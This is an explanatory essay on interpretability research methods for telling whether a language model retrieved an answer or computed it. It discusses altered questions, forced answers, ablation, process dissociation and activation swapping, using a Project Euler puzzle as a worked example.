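Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found the same order of events in a small network that learned labels for handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with their labels and then asked for the label of another example of one of them. To test which route the network used, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. A network that relies on the prompt should then give the swapped label, while one that relies on memory should give the label it learned in training. The network gave the swapped label early in training and the learned label later.

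Unlike an instance, this memory of the association between character and label was usable only if the correct label was somewhere in the prompt. Without the label, accuracy was barely better than chance. Extensive practice had produced a combination of recall and use of the prompt rather than direct retrieval.

The two routes also shared the network's second layer, which found a label and copied it to the output. This layer hardly changed when the network began to rely on memory. The change was in the first layer, which determined whether the second layer searched for the label using the example in the prompt or the learned association.

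Sharing parts with the memory route helped the early route, which uses the prompt, to develop. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels between prompts, so that memorising them was useless, the network was slow to learn to use the prompt. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished memorising. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". In Logan's race, by contrast, memory and the algorithm run independently.

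The training data could also affect which route lasted. Normally, the prompt showed a different drawing of the character from the one in the question. When the researchers used the same drawing in both places, the match was easier to find and the network kept relying on the prompt. A larger, 12-layer network also showed no sign of switching to memory under these conditions. More repetition therefore does not favour memory if the alternative is quicker to learn and just as accurate.

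Training can also stop while both routes are still active. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained a version of GPT-2 to add four numbers, but to give a memorised code instead of the sum when the last two numbers were one of ten particular pairs. They saved the model when it gave the code for some new problems containing those pairs and the correct sum for others. Swapping the first two numbers, which changes neither the sum nor the memorised pair, sometimes switched the model from one kind of answer to the other. Steering the neurons most closely associated with each behaviour turned 70.3% of the memorised answers into sums and 67.6% of the sums into memorised answers.

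## How can one tell which route produced a given answer?

A model that immediately answers 233,168 to the first Project Euler problem, which asks for the sum of all multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000, may have recalled the number or calculated it silently. Forcing an immediate answer therefore cannot distinguish the two routes. Changing the question can help, because a stored answer is correct only for the original question. No single test is conclusive, so researchers have to combine several.

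| Test | Access required | What it separates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered twin: change a familiar question so that its answer changes | Text | Recall of the familiar answer from computation of the new one | The model may have misread the change |
| Forced answer: make the model answer before or during its derivation | Text, including the start of the reply; probabilities help | Answers available early from answers that need the text | Early answers may come from recall or latent computation |
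| Derivation removed: replace it with filler, then ask for the answer | Same | Answers that need the text from answers that don't | Same; the text may also have prompted recall |
| Derivation corrupted: plant a mistake in it | Same | Answers that follow the text from answers that don't | A model that resists may have corrected the mistake |
| Probe | Activations | Information present early from information that appears later | The model may not use what the probe reads |
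| Steering | Activations, with the ability to change them | Directions that influence the answer from those that don't | The direction may represent something related to the answer |
| Ablation | Same | Components the answer needs from those it doesn't | A second route may take over, or both may share parts |
| Corpus frequency | Training data | Answers the model could have stored from those it probably couldn't | The model may have computed a common answer anyway |

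A model that answers correctly without a written derivation may have retrieved the answer from memory or computed it latently. Researchers sometimes treat such success as proof of memory. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) tracks accuracy with and without reasoning tokens to measure what a model has moved into long-term memory, on the hypothesis that stored knowledge needs no reasoning. That hypothesis, even if true, does not rule out latent computation.

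Someone with only a chat window can ask altered questions. Forcing answers and editing derivations work best when the researcher controls the start of the model's reply, which some companies don't allow. Next-token probabilities also show when the model nearly gave a rival answer. Outside researchers need an open model to use probes, steering and ablation. Only a few open models, such as OLMo, come with training text that anyone can search.

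### The puzzle and its altered twin

The puzzle's twin has a limit of 1,030, and its answer, 247,373, is probably not on the web. The table below shows the hypothetical results one would expect from a model that used only one route.

| Test | Retrieval | Latent computation | Computation through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered twin, limit 1,030 | 233,168 or another wrong number | 247,373 | 247,373 |
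| Forced immediate answer, limit 1,000 | 233,168 | 233,168 | Wrong |
| Forced immediate answer, limit 1,030 | 233,168 or another wrong number | 247,373 | Wrong |
| Derivation removed, limit 1,000 | 233,168 | 233,168 | Wrong |
| Derivation with 166,933 in place of 166,833 | 233,168 | 233,168 | 233,268 |
| Probe before the text | The answer only | Partial sums and the answer | Neither |
| Steering that adds 100 to an internal partial sum | 233,168 | 233,268 | No partial sum to steer yet |
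| Ablation of components that add | 233,168 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Corpus frequency | Correct only for limits common on the web | Success unrelated to frequency | Success unrelated to frequency |

A real model may have all three routes. If it can write out its steps, it could recall 233,168 for the original problem (limit 1,000) and calculate 247,373 for the twin (limit 1,030), so a correct answer to the twin does not show that it computed the original. Answers the model must give immediately are more informative. If it then gets the original right but the twin wrong, it probably recalled the original answer.

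One failure could be bad luck, so testing 20 nearby limits would be better. If the model could silently solve such sums half the time, and its failures were independent, it would miss all 20 only about one time in a million. If it gets most of them right, the test doesn't show which route produced the original answer, because a model that can compute 233,168 may still have recalled it.

The corrupted derivation is also more informative when it changes the answer. An answer of 233,268 shows that the model used the wrong partial sum in the text. An answer of 233,168 could come from memory, from silent computation, or from noticing and correcting the mistake. Similarly, a probe that fails to find 166,833 does not rule out computation, since the model could add the numbers in another way, such as in blocks of 15.

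Another kind of twin question reverses the original. Nabi cites a finding that models which learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", as if they had stored the fact in only one direction. One could therefore tell a model that the sum is 233,168 and ask for the limit. But working backwards is also a harder calculation, so a failure would not be clear evidence of retrieval.

### One answer or many?

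Some tests support conclusions only about sets of questions. If a model scores 90% on familiar problems and 60% on equally hard, unfamiliar versions of them, it probably recalled some of the answers to the familiar problems, but the scores do not show which ones. Comparing groups of questions by corpus frequency has the same limit.

The reasoning directions from earlier experiments also concern sets of questions, because they separate one kind of question from another. Hong and colleagues define memorisation as poor generalisation of reasoning, which describes performance across questions rather than a single stored answer.

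To draw a conclusion about one answer, researchers have to intervene on that question or give the model close variants of it. But often they only need to know how much a model relies on memory across a benchmark, and psychologists have a method for estimating that without identifying the route behind each answer.

### Process dissociation

People can recognise a word because they recollect where they came across it, or only because it feels familiar. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced process dissociation to measure how much each process contributes. The method compares a condition in which both processes favour the same response with one in which they favour different responses.

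*Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) describes one of Jacoby's experiments. People read some words, worked out others from anagrams, and then heard a third set. In one test they had to call a word "old" if it had appeared anywhere in the experiment, and in the other only if they had heard it. For a word they had read, both recollection and familiarity lead to "old" in the first test. In the second, familiarity still suggests "old", but someone who recollects reading the word will reject it.

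For a language model, familiar questions can serve as the first condition and conflict items as the second. Let *C* be the probability that computation succeeds and *R* the probability that retrieval supplies the stored answer. Suppose that the two are independent, and that the model gives the computed answer whenever it has both. Then

P(correct when the routes agree) = *C* + (1 − *C*)*R*

P(memorised answer when they conflict) = (1 − *C*)*R*

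Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *C*. In an invented case, a model answers 92% of familiar questions correctly and gives the memorised answer to 22% of the conflict items. This gives

*C* = 0.92 − 0.22 = 0.70

*R* = 0.22/(1 − 0.70) = 0.73

*Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* uses the same calculation for a task in which people see a face and then identify an object as a gun or a tool. There, *C* measures how well people tell the objects apart, and the other estimate measures how strongly the face biases their answers when they can't.

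In the invented case, memory supplied 22 of every 92 correct answers to familiar questions. A correct answer picked at random from these therefore has a 24% chance of having been recalled, but the method cannot identify which answers were recalled.

### Which route has priority?

The calculation assumed that computation decides the answer when both routes succeed. Psychologists express such assumptions as a multinomial processing tree, a diagram that branches according to whether each process succeeds. Gutkin and Heck (2025) explain in *Extensions of multinomial processing tree models for continuous variables* that these trees suit theories in which different processes can cause the same response. To find the probability of a response, one multiplies the probabilities along each path that leads to it and adds the products.

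The tree for the invented case branches first on whether computation succeeds and then, if it fails, on whether retrieval succeeds. Miles, Brett and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Models of Cognition and Action*, stress that this order describes which process controls the answer, not which finishes first. A slower process can override one that has already finished.

Now suppose that retrieval has priority. The model gives the memorised answer to every conflict item for which it has one, so *R* is simply 0.22. Computation supplies the other correct answers to familiar questions, which means that

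0.92 = *R* + (1 − *R*)*C*, so *C* = 0.70/0.78 = 0.90

| | Computation has priority | Retrieval has priority |
|---|---|---|
| How often computation succeeds (*C*) | 70% | 90% |
| How often retrieval succeeds (*R*) | 73% | 22% |
| Answers that computation supplies | 70% | 70% |
| Answers that retrieval supplies | 22% | 22% |
| Neither succeeds | 8% | 8% |

The assumed order of priority greatly changes the estimates of what each route can do, but not the share of answers each supplies. If computation has priority, the model has stored answers to almost three-quarters of the questions and usually overrides them, whereas if retrieval has priority, it has stored answers to fewer than a quarter and uses every one. The two models would behave very differently if they could not compute.

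Miles and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. In one task, people had to vote quickly for or against politicians after a political word flashed on the screen. The researchers fitted one tree that gave priority to people's intentions and another that gave priority to the word's automatic influence. The two trees fitted the data equally well. For liberals, the first tree gave estimates of 0.29 for intentions and 0.18 for the word, and the second gave 0.33 and 0.13. In both trees, intentions determined 29% of the votes and the flashed words 13%.

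The fit sometimes reveals the order of the processes. In simulations with simpler two-choice trees, Miles and colleagues could identify the correct order in every case only if both processes had a low probability of success. The wrong tree fitted far worse than the right one when both probabilities were 0.3, but equally well when both were 0.7.

This way out is not available for puzzles with open-ended answers, where the computed answer, the memorised answer and all other answers are distinct. Take any values of *C* and *R* for a tree in which computation has priority. A tree in which retrieval has priority predicts exactly the same answers if its values are

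*R*′ = (1 − *C*)*R* and *C*′ = *C*/(1 − *R*′)

Both values lie between 0 and 1 unless retrieval supplies every answer, so collecting more conflict items of the same kind would never show which route has priority.

### Forced answers at several points

Researchers could settle it by limiting how far computation gets. Suppose that the model in the invented case can compute only by writing, and that half of its successful calculations are complete halfway through the derivation. If researchers force it to answer the conflict items at three points, the two orders predict:

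| Point at which the model must answer | Computation has priority | Retrieval has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Before the derivation | 73% memorised, 0% computed | 22% memorised, 0% computed |
| Halfway through | 48% memorised, 35% computed | 22% memorised, 35% computed |
| At the end | 22% memorised, 70% computed | 22% memorised, 70% computed |

If computation has priority, memorised answers are common at first and computed ones gradually replace them. If retrieval has priority, memorised answers are present from the start and remain, while computed answers replace only wrong guesses. The final row is the same in both columns, so ordinary testing does not reveal the difference.

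Wang and colleagues' results look more like the first column, since derivations seem to have overridden most of the planted answers. A third possible pattern is that memorised answers become more common as the derivation grows. In that case the text would probably be prompting recall, which neither tree includes.

The first row will be less clear-cut in practice, because some models can do a lot of computation without writing out the steps. If a model gives computed answers before it writes anything, researchers could switch to longer problems. Interruptions may also disturb the model, so it helps to check that the answers it is forced to give at the end match those it gives without interruption.

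Psychologists use response deadlines similarly. Balota describes evidence that familiarity contributes more to fast recognition judgements and recollection more to slow ones. Researchers can also build response times into the tree, and *A Tutorial on Response-Time Extended Multinomial Processing Tree Models in Social Cognition* (Wilson, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) is a guide to doing so. *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects* compares several trees of this kind to study how readers respond to Instagram posts with visible like counts. A language model's forward pass has no comparable response time, so researchers have to force answers at several points instead.

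### When the estimates mislead

Critics of process dissociation have focused on its assumption that recollection and familiarity are independent. Balota recounts that Curran and Hintzman found correlations between the estimates of the two processes. Jacoby and Shrout replied that averaging over people or items can produce such correlations even if the processes are independent on each item.

Averaging can also distort the estimates. Suppose half the questions on a benchmark are easy and famous, and the other half are hard and obscure. Each route succeeds on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. The routes are independent within each half, and computation has priority.

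| | Correct when routes agree | Memorised answer when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and famous | 99% | 9% |
| Hard and obscure | 51% | 21% |
| Whole benchmark | 75% | 15% |

For the whole benchmark, the true averages of *C* and *R* are both 0.60. The formulas give *C* = 0.60 but *R* = 0.15/0.40 = 0.38, so they would understate how much the model remembers. Project Euler has this structure because its early problems are both easier and better known. Each range of its problems would therefore need its own estimate.

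Language models may also violate independence within a single question. Du and colleagues found that their small models partly relied on the machinery for addition to recall wrong sums they had memorised, though the researchers caution that larger models might behave differently. If retrieval needs part of the computation, retrieval and computation will tend to fail on the same items.

The method also assumes that each process works equally well in both conditions. Changing a question's wording may make it a weaker cue for the stored answer. Suppose that computation always succeeds 70% of the time, but retrieval succeeds on 90% of the original questions and only 60% of the altered ones. The model will then get 97% of the originals right and give the memorised answer to 18% of the altered questions. From these figures, the formulas give *C* = 0.79 and *R* = 0.86, which overstates the model's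 true computation rate of 0.70. Small edits that leave most of the wording intact should reduce this error, but they are also easier to misread.

One check is to change something that should affect only one process. Balota cites a review of 20 studies in which factors such as divided attention changed the estimate for recollection by 0.24 on average and the estimate for familiarity by only 0.002. In a version of the Stroop task, people named the colour of a printed colour word under time pressure. The estimate for reading the word was 0.30 when the word and colour usually disagreed and 0.56 when they usually agreed, while the estimate for naming the colour hardly changed (0.88 and 0.84).

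With a language model, shortening the derivation should lower *C* without changing *R*, while repeating an answer more often in training should raise *R* without changing *C*. If each of these changes affected both estimates, the estimates would not be measuring separate routes.

Even then, the simple trees are valid only if one route determines each answer. If the model blends the routes by adding their logits, no single route supplies the answer, and the blending cannot be detected from answer frequencies alone.

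### Why ablation can miss a route

Disabling a route seems to be the most direct way to find out whether a model uses it, but accuracy may hardly change if another route can take over. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, created a clear case of this with small language models made of separate modules. One module has information about who is holding each object, and another has information about where each person is. To say where the football is, the model has to combine the two.

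The modules normally communicate through a shared channel called a workspace. The researchers added a second channel to two of the models and trained them with the workspace switched off in half of the examples. They then tested each model on 512 questions with one or both channels set to zero.

| Correct answers out of 512 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels working | 364 | 363 |
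| Workspace off | 342 | 357 |
| Second channel off | 363 | 366 |
| Both off | 120 | 147 |

The models lost 244 and 216 answers with both channels switched off, but only 22 and 6 with just the workspace off, and 1 and 0 with just the second channel off. Someone who tested the channels only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the models barely needed either.

The type of ablation also mattered. When He and Wu replaced the workspace's messages with messages from other questions instead of zeros, the models lost 96 and 84 answers. The models had learned to manage with an empty workspace, but messages from the wrong question still misled them. The example is extreme because of this training, and its two channels are not memory and computation. It shows that ablation can miss a route the model is using, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

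In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in GPT-2 small, which was not trained to withstand ablation. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model's logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than for "John". Three attention heads normally produce much of this lead, yet removing them changes it by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

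To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much removing a component matters before and after they remove the main ones. Removing a backup matters more afterward. The score from this comparison ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The score no longer identified the backups when they replaced the main components in this test with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

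Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether such components are really dormant until something fails. They studied four larger models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers adjusted the true-or-false signal in those neurons by a factor λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict:

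support = *b* + γλ

Here *b* is the component's support when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal even in the intact model, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. When the signal disappears, a counterweight stops opposing it, and an observer could mistake this for a backup switching on.

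They found the same pattern in the GPT-2 task. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. If they are right, an answer that survives ablation is not necessarily evidence of a second route. It may survive because the ablation also removed something that the intact model was counteracting.

Ablation would reveal more about memory and computation if researchers disabled each route separately and then both together. If the model still answered the Project Euler puzzle with 233,168 when either route was disabled, but not when both were, each route could probably produce the answer without the other. The test would still not show which route the intact model had relied on, and parts shared by both routes could make the result hard to interpret.

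### Swapping an intermediate result

He and Wu found a way to detect a route that the model uses but doesn't need. They take an internal message from one question and insert it into another, choosing the questions so that each explanation predicts a different answer. For example, the first question might place Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital, while the second places Bill in the kitchen with the football. They then take the message about who has the football from the second question and insert it into the first.

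| Answer | What the receiving module did |
|---|---|
| Room | Ignored the message |
| Kitchen | Passed on an answer that the message already contained |
| Hospital | Combined "Bill" with its own knowledge of where Bill is |

In the two-channel models, inserting a workspace message produced the combined answer in 76 and 134 more cases out of 512, compared with 3 and 2 more for random noise of the same size. The models therefore used the workspace, even though they could answer almost as well without it.

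The method also distinguished two other models that looked alike on ordinary tests. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly and failed without the workspace. After the swap, one gave the ready-made answer in 511 cases, and the other gave the combined answer in all 512. He and Wu also tried the swap on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model, in a task where it named a person and then looked up that person's code in a table. The number of combined answers rose from 12 to 71 out of 128.

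A similar swap could test a single answer to the Project Euler puzzle. Researchers would first have to find where the model represents the sum of the multiples of 3. While it worked on the limit of 1,000, they would replace that sum with 176,988, the corresponding sum for 1,030. If the inserted activations already contained the other question's final answer, the model should say 247,373. If it added the new sum to its own remaining sums, it should say

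176,988 + 99,500 − 33,165 = 243,323

An answer of 243,323 would be strong evidence of computation, because the model could hardly have memorised a number that is not the answer to either question. If the model still gave 233,168, it might have recalled the answer or calculated it by a method that does not use the sum the researchers replaced.
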